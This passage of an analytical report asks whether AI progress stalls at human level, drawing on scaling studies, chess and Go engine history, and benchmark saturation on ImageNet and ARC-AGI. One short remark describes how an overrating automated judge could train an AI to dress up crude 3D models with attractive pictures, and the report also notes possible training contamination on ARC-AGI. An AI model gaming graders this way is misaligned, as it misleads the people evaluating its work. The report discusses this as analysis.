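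*Meek Models* compares large and small budgets, and the best models in it keep improving, since the large developer's loss falls every year, though by less each time. If the argument is right, it gives a reason to expect cheap models to become nearly as good as expensive ones. It doesn't imply that progress will stop at human level, because the formula has no term for human ability.

#### Do small budgets share in the progress?

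The argument depends on better methods helping a $1,000 project as much as a $300 million one. The figure of 2.8 a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who judged from past models that a project's size made little difference to the gain from better methods. The three researchers who wrote *Meek Models* later helped test this experimentally and found that size made a large difference.

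*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues 2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Earlier estimates had put the total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold for small projects. Their largest models had only about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so their conclusions about large projects are extrapolations.

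Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested small projects in a different way. They trained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on fairly easy questions. Better data multiplied efficiency by 12, and better model design multiplied it by 3.7. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The rate in *Meek Models* would have produced about a 480-fold gain over the same six years.

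If the small developer's methods improve 1.9-fold a year while its rival's improve 2.8-fold, the gap after ten years is about 0.18 instead of 0.09. The gap still closes eventually, but more slowly. Secrecy could slow it further, because a small developer can't use methods it doesn't know about. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023.

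#### Do returns diminish steadily?

Under the formula, if efficiency and spending grow at constant rates, loss should fall by less each year. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, which is seven times as fast.

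The explanation may be fairly ordinary. gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, the long-run curve might not have changed much. But if a leader can make several years' worth of progress in a few months, the smooth curve in *Meek Models* is a poor guide to when the leader's advantage will peak.

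*Meek Models* offers little evidence on actual gaps between models. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came very close to the best models at any price. But when Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson looked at small models instead of cheap ones, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. No model can score above 100%, so scores on MMLU-Pro would eventually converge even if the best models were pulling further ahead on harder work.

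#### Does loss measure what matters?

Loss measures only how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the capability gain from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

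*Meek Models* acknowledges this weakness. It explains convergence as models getting closer to a fixed target, human text, and leaves open what happens when they learn from data they generate themselves. By April 2026, there was evidence that such methods had sped up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by models trained to reason at length before they answer.

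The *Meek Models* team and two colleagues proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) that if a measure has an upper limit, small budgets always catch up eventually. Without an upper limit, they catch up only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. The score in the worked example grows faster than that. If the leader there also increased its budget 3.6-fold a year, its lead would grow by about 5.5 points every year.

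So *Meek Models* does depend on a ceiling, because loss can't fall below 1.7. All models get closer to that limit, though none reaches it. Whether models trained on small budgets catch up on a real task depends on whether the useful measure of that task also has a limit.

Often the same ability has one measure with a limit and another without. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a task with many steps, all of which must succeed. If each step fails with probability ε, the number of steps a model can complete with probability q is

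n = log(q) / log(1 − ε)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing a 693-step task. An increase of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy therefore lets the model handle tasks ten times as long. Task length can keep growing with no apparent limit, even though per-step accuracy is already close to 100%.

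A programmer who checks an agent's work every few hours mainly wants the agent to get tasks of that length right. As accuracy on those tasks approaches 100%, the programmer will notice less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, and might reasonably choose by price. Another programmer, who wants to hand over the longest job possible, will still see a large improvement from the better model.

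## What happened in chess and Go after machines passed the best players?

Machines have played chess better than any person for about twenty years, and Go for about ten, so these games show what can happen long after AI matches the best people at a task. In both games, machines kept getting stronger while also becoming much cheaper to run.

### Chess ratings after 2006

An Elo rating rises when a player wins and falls when the player loses. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the score, with a draw counting as half a point. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

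The first complete chess program, written around 1957, had a rating of roughly 800, about the level of a human beginner, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Forty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, but six games are too few to show which was the stronger player. AI Impacts dates the point when programs passed the best humans to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. The highest human rating at the time was Kasparov's 2,851. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) instead chooses 2005, based on a program called Shredder, but Shredder was rated only 2,808 on the same list, so 2006 seems safer. The last major match between a world champion and a computer was also in 2006, and the computer won.

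Chess programs' progress barely slowed after they passed the best human players in 2006, which suggests that human level was not a natural stopping point. The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 2,902 in 2006, or about 58 points a year. It then rose about 48 points a year, to 3,573 by the end of 2020. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump in the list between 1984 and 2018. It came in 2008 and equaled about four years of ordinary progress, partly because the association had started testing some programs on faster computers.

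Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the human baseline rises as the tools improve, but in chess it rose much less than the machines' ratings. The highest human rating went from 2,851 to 2,882, a gain of 31 points, while the machines gained several hundred. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014, and AI Impacts points out that machines probably helped, because top players learn from them.

The Swedish association ended its list in 2023, but other testers have continued. On the list that Pohl (2026) updated on 5 December, the free program Stockfish 19 is rated 3,905, compared with 3,811 for Stockfish 16, released in June 2023. The 94-point difference is a direct measurement, since Stockfish 16 scored 36.9% in 3,000 games against Stockfish 19. The distance to Carlsen is much less certain, because programs at this level get their ratings by playing each other. Pohl calls these ratings "Celo", for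 computer Elo, and warns that they aren't human ratings.

The developers' own figures are higher: up to 46 points each for Stockfish 17 and 18 and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, or as much as 136 in total. Hippke found a similar discrepancy in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Between versions 3 and 13, Stockfish gained 631 points in its developers' tests of new versions against old ones, but only 379 on a list that included many other programs. Testing a program against its own earlier versions therefore exaggerates progress, though even the smaller figures are large for a task at which machines had already surpassed all humans.

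### The same strength at lower cost

To find out how much computation superhuman chess needs, Hippke gave Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, less and less time per move. At full speed it examined about 17.5 million positions per move and had a rating of 3,302. Hippke had it play a copy with half the time, measured how many rating points the copy lost, and repeated this with the slower copy, for twelve halvings in all.

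| Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Kasparov's level falls between the third and fourth rows, so the program could match a world champion with roughly 1/200 of its normal computation. In the first version of the experiment, in 2020, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would be rated about 3,000 on a home computer from 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, and would equal Kasparov on a 1994 processor. The 2021 version used speeds measured by running Stockfish on old machines, and it put Kasparov's level at 1997 hardware instead. Hippke trusts the second estimate more. By either estimate, if anyone had known how to write the program, an ordinary computer of the late 1990s could have done what IBM needed a supercomputer to do.

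The estimates are rough. For computers built before about 2000, the speed matched to each year could be off by a factor of a few. Hippke also had to recompile the program for the oldest processors, and a version designed for them might have played better. The ladder consists of games between copies of one program, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so the weakest copies' ratings may be too low.

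The results also show strong diminishing returns. Stockfish 8 lost 14 points from the first halving of its computation and 335 from the last. Doubling its computation would have added little, but this doesn't show that it was close to the limit of chess.

That conclusion would have been wrong, because the flat part of Hippke's curve was a limit of one program's method. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish 8 and drew the other 72. AlphaZero ran on specialised chips, so the contest was unequal, but it showed that Stockfish 8 still made mistakes that a better player could exploit. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and the new version won about ten times as many pairs of games against the previous version as it lost. The curve varied even among conventional programs: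 returns for Houdini 3, from 2013, started to diminish at several times as many positions per move.

Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* separates the effects of better programs and better computers. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those years, good home processors became only about eight times faster at running Stockfish. With eight times the computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points, half of the 379-point gap on the independent list or 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke concludes that better programs account for 50 to 70% of the progress and better hardware for the rest. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the shares could differ at slower tournament speeds.

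Users can also use a better program for speed instead of strength, which is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. Stockfish's developers said that upgrading from version 14 to 17 would let users analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality. Users who kept the same settings would get stronger play instead. Deep Blue had examined 200 million positions a second, but by 2009 a phone running Pocket Fritz 4 could win a tournament with a performance rating of 2,898 while examining fewer than 20,000, as the programmer Jeff Atwood reports in *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*.

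Chess programs were good enough for most players by 2009, but developers kept making them stronger. Under the "good enough" argument, development should have turned to price. One reason it didn't is that Stockfish doesn't depend on customers. Volunteers write it, and they have donated more than 20,900 years of processor time to test changes in over 10 billion games. Finding the next 40 rating points takes much more computing power than running the program.

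### Two forecasts that failed

In *Chess*, a 2006 post on the blog Coding Horror, Atwood argued that faster hardware and better algorithms were "unlikely to result in meaningful gains from here on out" because the number of possible positions was so large. The chess engine Rybka passed the best human rating that same year. About ten years later, Atwood called the forecast "totally completely wrong".

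Atwood's prediction about hardware was not far off. Atwood's home computer examined 4.5 million positions a second in 2006, and its successor examined 17.2 million a decade later, still less than a tenth of Deep Blue's speed. Atwood was wrong about the programs, which came to skip bad moves instead of examining everything. The size of the game was also a poor reason to expect a halt. It makes perfect play hard to reach, but it also means the best people are probably far from perfect, so a program can beat them without being close to perfect itself.

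Atwood also quoted the statistician Jeff Sonas, who observed that computers were beating everyone outside the top 200, while the top 20 kept drawing their matches and the rest of the top 200 still scored 35 to 40%, as they had a few years earlier. Sonas wrote, "I'm not convinced that the computers will zoom past the grandmasters", and said that everything depended on which side improved faster. Atwood overstated this view by citing Sonas as believing that computers would never consistently defeat the best players.

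That was the right question, and Sonas had data, but matches against people were a slow and noisy measure of the machines' progress. Ratings on the Swedish list, where programs played each other, had risen steadily for two decades. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected the best program to pass Kasparov within a few years and had no reason to expect it to stop there.

### A ceiling set by draws

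A much better argument for a limit in chess is based on the game itself rather than on people. In August 2026, Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, argued in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no player will ever exceed a rating of about 4,000. Friedel reasons that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a strong enough player can always force a draw, no matter how much more its opponent can calculate.

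Nobody has proved that chess is a draw, though most experts think so. If they are right, the ceiling follows from the definition of a rating. Suppose a perfect player never loses, and today's best program draws a share q of its games against it. The perfect player's lead in rating points is then

lead = 400 × log₁₀((2 − q) / q)

The program would be 35 points below perfection if it could draw nine games in ten, and 191 points below if it could draw only half. The argument shows that a ceiling exists, but its height depends on q, which nobody can measure without a perfect player.

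Friedel estimates the ceiling at 4,000 but doesn't derive the figure. A reader of the article reported estimating about 3,800 around 2010, by extending the trend in how often programs drew, and now thinks 3,700 may be closer. Stockfish 18 has passed both of the reader's figures on Pohl's list, with a rating of 3,875. This doesn't refute them, because each list has its own scale, and for the same reason a limit of 4,000 means little unless the list is specified. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, and at 3,829 in another shuffled variant.

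The programs seem to be getting closer to the ceiling. Pohl starts games from openings that give White an advantage, because programs this strong would otherwise draw too often to be told apart. Even so, 63% of the 39,000 games on his list were draws, and Black won only 41 games. The Swedish list hardly moved in its last years. Its top rating at the end of 2023 was 3,586, just 13 points higher than three years earlier. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) had reported the list's first rating above 3,600, for a program called Lc0, but that rating was based on only 297 games. Pohl's list, with its lopsided openings, has risen by about 30 points a year since 2023.

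Some of the slowdown on the Swedish list may therefore come from the test. If both programs can hold a balanced position, the game ends in a draw even if one is stronger, and a tester has to find harder positions to see the difference. But that difference may no longer matter to someone who wants the best move in an ordinary game.

Checkers has already reached this point. In 2007, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play from the normal starting position is a draw, and produced a program that cannot lose. Better checkers programs can now use less computation, but they can't beat that one. If chess reaches the same point, progress there will also shift from capability to efficiency, but at a level hundreds of rating points above the best human player. Programs gained 671 points on the Swedish rating list between 2006 and 2020, about a third of the gap between a beginner and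 Carlsen.

### Go

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and for decades programs played it badly. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. One version ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips.

DeepMind then stopped training on human games. In 2017 it reported that AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules, had trained for three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days, played 29 million games against itself, and reached a rating of 5,185 on DeepMind's own scale, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. AlphaGo Zero also needed less hardware, running on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, while the earlier version had used 48. Within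 about a year and a half of passing the best players, Go programs had improved greatly in both capability and efficiency.

Training still took a lot of computation. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a public reproduction of DeepMind's method, used about 2,000 graphics chips for two weeks. In 2019, the programmer David Wu reported that the program KataGo had surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 chips, with about a fiftieth of the computation. This was mainly an efficiency gain, since it let a small group train a superhuman Go program. But Wu and a community of volunteers kept training KataGo, and it became much stronger than ELF OpenGo.

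KataGo also had a serious weakness. Researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a second program to find positions that KataGo misjudged. By 2023 the second program was winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the second program. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned its strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help. KataGo's high average rating had hidden this weakness. Fixing such weaknesses is also a capability gain, and it may be more useful to users than another 100 rating points.

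### What the games have in common with other work

Chess and Go show that there is no general barrier at human level. In both games, the best human players fell well short of perfect play, and nothing unusual happened when programs passed them.

The record is less useful for predicting how far machines will go on other tasks. Both games have exact rules, so a computer can simulate them perfectly and determine who won. A program can therefore generate its own practice games, limited only by computation, without needing a person to judge the results. Very little paid work is like this, though formal proofs and some programming come close. Faults in a legal opinion or a building design might take years to appear, and experts may still disagree about them.

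Games also reward small advantages. A slightly better player wins more often, so players have a reason to keep improving as long as their rivals do. A translation or a tax return has no opponent, and once it is correct, there may be little more to gain. Financial trading and computer security are more like chess in this respect, though their rules are much less exact.

Chess and Go also involve no luck, so a better program could close the whole gap between the best person and perfect play. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept everything in the chess record and still expect AI to predict elections little better than people do, because much of the error there may be irreducible. A system that learns to forecast elections also gets less practice, because it has to wait for countries to hold them, whereas AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games in 40 days.

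## Do scores stop near human level because the systems do, or because the tests do?

Most tests of AI are less open-ended than chess. Like school exams, they have a fixed list of questions, an answer key that people wrote and a top score of 100%. Scores on such a test must eventually flatten, even if the systems taking it keep improving, and they often flatten near skilled people's scores.

### How a test runs out

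One reason is that answer keys contain mistakes. If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 94%, and it could score higher only by repeating the key's mistakes. The table gives the measured error rate of a system as it improves, assuming that its own mistakes never match the key's.

| True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15.4% |
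| 1% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 6.1% |

By the last row, the system makes 100 times fewer mistakes than in the first, but its measured error rate has fallen by only about 60%. Between the last two rows, it goes on to make 10 times fewer mistakes, but its score rises by less than one point.

The same answer key lowers people's scores too. An expert who is right 97% of the time would score about 91%, so even a perfect system could lead the expert by only three points. Chance also makes systems harder to compare. On a 100-question test, a system that gets 98% right on average will often score 97% or 99%, so a tester can't distinguish it from a slightly better one.

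Researchers call a test saturated when it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a test as saturated if the top models' scores are too close together to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are close together but well below that ceiling, the test has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may raise them again. Of the 60 language-model tests they examined, 29 were highly saturated. Older tests and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, although only four of the tests had secret questions.

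This definition doesn't depend on human performance, so models can outscore people on a test without saturating it, as long as their scores still clearly differ. Saturation may be good news if the test is sound and models have mastered the task, but a faulty test can also make scores level off. Akhtar and colleagues cite the example of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing had checks that rejected working solutions.

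### ImageNet

ImageNet was the main test of image recognition in the 2010s. In its yearly competition, a program had five guesses at what a photograph showed, chosen from a list of 1,000 categories, and an image counted as an error if none of them matched the label. The human error rate usually quoted, 5.1%, came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) reports that this annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second annotator labelled 258 and got 12% wrong. In February 2015, a Microsoft team led by Kaiming He reported an error rate of 4.94%, just below the first annotator's.

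Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller later estimated, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in the set of images normally used for testing. Other labels were correct but incomplete. A photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mug, but the answer key lists only one object.

We can roughly estimate how much of the flattening came from the labels. By 2022, the best models' first guess matched the original label a little over 90% of the time. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) used a version of the test that accepts any correct label, and the best models scored over 97%. They then reviewed every remaining mistake by a few top models and judged that nearly half were not mistakes. On these figures, the error rate falls from almost 10% to about 1.5%, so the labels were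 responsible for something like 85% of the apparent errors. This estimate is rough because the two accuracy figures come from somewhat different sets of images. The models still had real faults, and about 40% of those remaining mistakes were obvious to a human reviewer.

Bad labels can exaggerate progress as well as hide it. Beyer and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for *Are We Done with ImageNet?* and found that recent models' gains were much smaller on the new labels than on the old ones, probably because the models had been learning the quirks of the original labelling. Bad labels may also have made machines seem to pass people earlier than they did. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar and colleagues (2020) trained five people for the task and accepted any correct label. Only the latest models, from 2020, equalled the best of the five, and people were still 4 points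 ahead on everyday objects, as opposed to plants and animals.

Meanwhile, according to figures from Pilz and colleagues, training a program to 93% accuracy became about 200 times cheaper between 2017 and 2021. Progress on this task did partly shift from capability to efficiency soon after machines reached human level, because with a true error rate of perhaps 1.5%, there was little left to gain. But models were still improving more than their scores suggested, so looking only at top scores and prices would have exaggerated the shift.

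### ARC-AGI version 1

The puzzles on which OpenAI's o3 came close to human level in 2024 belong to ARC-AGI, a series that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't prepared for. In versions 1 and 2, each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid.

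| System | Score on version 1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Early o3, December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

In the first year the score rose by three points and the cost fell by a factor of about 390. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that by July 2026 a Chinese open model scored slightly higher than the early o3 for less than 1/200,000 of the price. In 19 months, AI went from about 900 times the human price to 1/250 of it. The starting figure is uncertain because OpenAI never sold the version of o3 that was tested. ARC Prize has repriced that run twice, most recently at the list price of a related model. But even if the true cost was a tenth as high, the price fell by a factor of more than 20,000 while the score changed little, as we would expect if the argument is right.

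The top score rose again in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 98.5%. Nine later entries from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the same score on ARC Prize's *Results* page, and no entry has a higher one. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took the test's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. A chart of the best scores on version 1 would therefore show AI rising to the level of these two people and stopping there.

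It is very unlikely that three companies' systems all reached the limit of their ability at 98.5%. The set has only 100 puzzles, so the systems may all be failing the same one or two, either because those are unusually hard or because something is wrong with them. On version 2, the ten tied entries scored from 89.2% to 95.8%.

### ARC-AGI version 2

Version 2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. Two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The human score of 100% on version 2 is therefore the group's combined score, and a typical member would score lower.

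OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle test in May 2025. By the end of that year, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq then built a system around Gemini that repeatedly checked and revised its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31. The score rose 23 points for 38 times the cost, so at that stage developers could still improve performance by spending more.

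Scores and cost per puzzle both improved in 2026. In July, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% at $0.04 per puzzle, beating Poetiq's result at less than 1/700 of the cost. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. The record has since risen only slightly, to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. For most of the time since version 2's release, capability and efficiency rose together, and capability gains shrank only when scores neared the maximum.

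Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as one of the tests that had resisted saturation, but it has since caught up with the others. Their index runs from 0 to 1 and compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in those scores:

index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²)

On version 1 the top five scores are identical, so the index is 1. On version 2 they span two points, which gives an index of about 0.96, well into the highest category. This result depends on a cautious assumption about uncertainty, which treats the test's 120 puzzles as only about 11. If all 120 count, the index falls to 0.61, which means version 2 can still separate the best models to some extent.

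The scores may also overstate how well the systems handle unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers that ARC-AGI's data files use for them, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The foundation thinks frontier models have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers by computer and train on the successes, until hardly anything on the real test is unfamiliar. If the foundation is right, some of the rise from 3% to 95.8% reflects practice at one kind of puzzle.

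Small systems closed most of the gap within a year. ARC Prize runs a competition whose entries must run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours, using a freely available language model compressed to fit in the memory of four modest graphics chips. For people with a small budget, this was a large gain in capability, even though more expensive systems had reached similar scores months earlier.

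### ARC-AGI version 3

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

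The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level, it compares them with the number taken by the median person among those who finished the level:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the median person needed 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A system that finishes only some of the levels can't earn more than those levels' share, and no game can score above 100%. The foundation's paper is inconsistent about whether the maximum applies before or after squaring, but *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, applies it after.

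The number of actions measures how much experience a system needs to learn a game. Computation between moves doesn't affect the score, so a system can use vast amounts of it and still score 100%. In this report's terms, a higher score on version 3 is therefore closer to a capability gain than an efficiency gain, even though the foundation calls the measure "action efficiency".

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as quickly as the median person, would have scored 6.7%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for newer models. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% for a model released in early September.

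#### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from an adapted set-up. It scored 62.7% in the standard one, which is the same for every developer's models. The set-ups differ mainly in memory. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and condenses the record when it gets too long. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted set-up and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

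OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. According to The Decoder, Chollet concedes "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but accepts this as long as they report the settings and costs.

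A test can also hold scores well below human level. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% with the standard set-up and 100% with better memory, so someone who saw only the standard results might think the model had stalled. ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up because it thinks a truly general system should be able to manage its own notes. On that view, the missing 30 points show a real weakness, but more in note-keeping than in working out how games work.

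The adapted set-up was also cheaper, with Astra's 99.9% score costing about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its 62.7%. The test set has 55 games, so $19,000 is about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished. Astra therefore cost roughly 20 times as much as a person, so efficiency can still improve a lot even though the score has almost no room to rise. Efficiency already seems to be improving. Frieder's version 3 entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard after nine hours on a single graphics chip, although it was designed specifically for these games.

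### Catching up with people, or passing them?

On versions 1 and 2, the later gains were mostly in cost, as the argument predicts, and version 3 seems likely to go the same way. But a test with a maximum score will produce this pattern whether or not systems are still becoming more capable. A better check is whether systems that score alike on an old version also score alike on a new one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on version 1, so judging by that version alone, they would differ only in price. On version 2 they are about two points apart, and on version 3 Sonnet scores 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Differences in set-up could explain some of that last gap, but probably not most of it.

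A sceptic can fairly reply that all these gains are AI catching up with people. ARC Prize builds its tests from things that ordinary people can do and AI can't. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize dropped or revised any game that was too hard for its human players, and kept a game only if at least two people had beaten it. Chollet wrote in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Tests designed on that principle can show where AI falls short of people, but they include no puzzles that people can't solve. The sceptic could therefore accept every capability gain on ARC-AGI and still expect progress to stop once AI no longer falls short.

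That makes the series much better evidence about premise 1, that AI is close to human level on most tasks, than about premise 2, that little can be gained beyond that level. Frontier models scored under 1% on version 3 in May 2026, yet a month later a forecaster could still have concluded from version 1 that AI reasoned about as well as people.

Version 3 contains some evidence about performance above human level, but the scoring rule hides most of it. In the adapted set-up at its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. Level scores are capped, so a system that takes about 7% fewer actions than the median person already earns the maximum for a level. Without any caps, a system that took 51.7% fewer on every level would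 score about 430%.

The comparison is with the median for untrained members of the public who finished a level on their only try, so it doesn't show that Astra would beat the best human player. The number of actions also can't keep falling for ever, because every level has a shortest possible solution, and a player who doesn't know the rules will usually need more actions than that. But there is no reason to think the limit is at the human median, or 7% below it. If ARC Prize publishes the same action counts for later models, they will show whether those models are still getting closer to the minimum, even though their scores can no longer rise.

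## Can systems that learn from people outperform them?

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, so its play was not limited to the human level. Developers train language models, by contrast, first on text that people wrote and later also on people's ratings of the models' answers. If progress stalls near human level, this dependence on people is the most likely reason.

### Why human data might set a limit

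In pretraining, a model learns to predict what people write next, including their mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out what this implies in an ideal case, where the model has unlimited data and each of k people is equally likely to have answered any question. The best predictor gives every answer its average probability across those people. If the model then picks its answers at random according to those probabilities, its expected score, R, is the average of theirs:

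R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) ÷ k

A model that imitates a group of people scores their average, which can't be higher than the best person's score. If three people would score 90, 70 and 50, the model scores 70. If it can tell from the context that the best of the three is writing, it can imitate that person alone, but that only raises its score to 90.

Training on people's ratings can take a model somewhat further, because people often recognise work that is better than they could produce. Many readers can tell which of two novels is better without being able to write either. But raters can't reward an advantage they don't notice. If one of two bridge designs is safer because of an effect that no engineer knows about, raters may well prefer the other. Training can also favour work that merely looks good. For example, if the automated judge that overrated GPT-5.5's freelance projects had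 been used in training, it could have trained an AI system to put attractive pictures in front of crude 3D models.

Data better than the best people can write is also hard to produce. Copying an ability is much easier than discovering it, which is why a teenager can learn in a year the calculus that some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century had to invent. Human text is a good source of training data for the same reason, since people have already made the observations, run the experiments and been through most of the failed attempts. A system that has caught up with them has to gather its own evidence, which in medicine can mean a trial lasting years. On this argument, systems could still pass human level, but each further gain would take far more time and effort than the ones before.

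### Averaging out errors

The proof about averages assumes that the model picks answers at random, but developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, written τ. The model raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two chess moves have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At a temperature near zero, the model chooses the first move almost every time.

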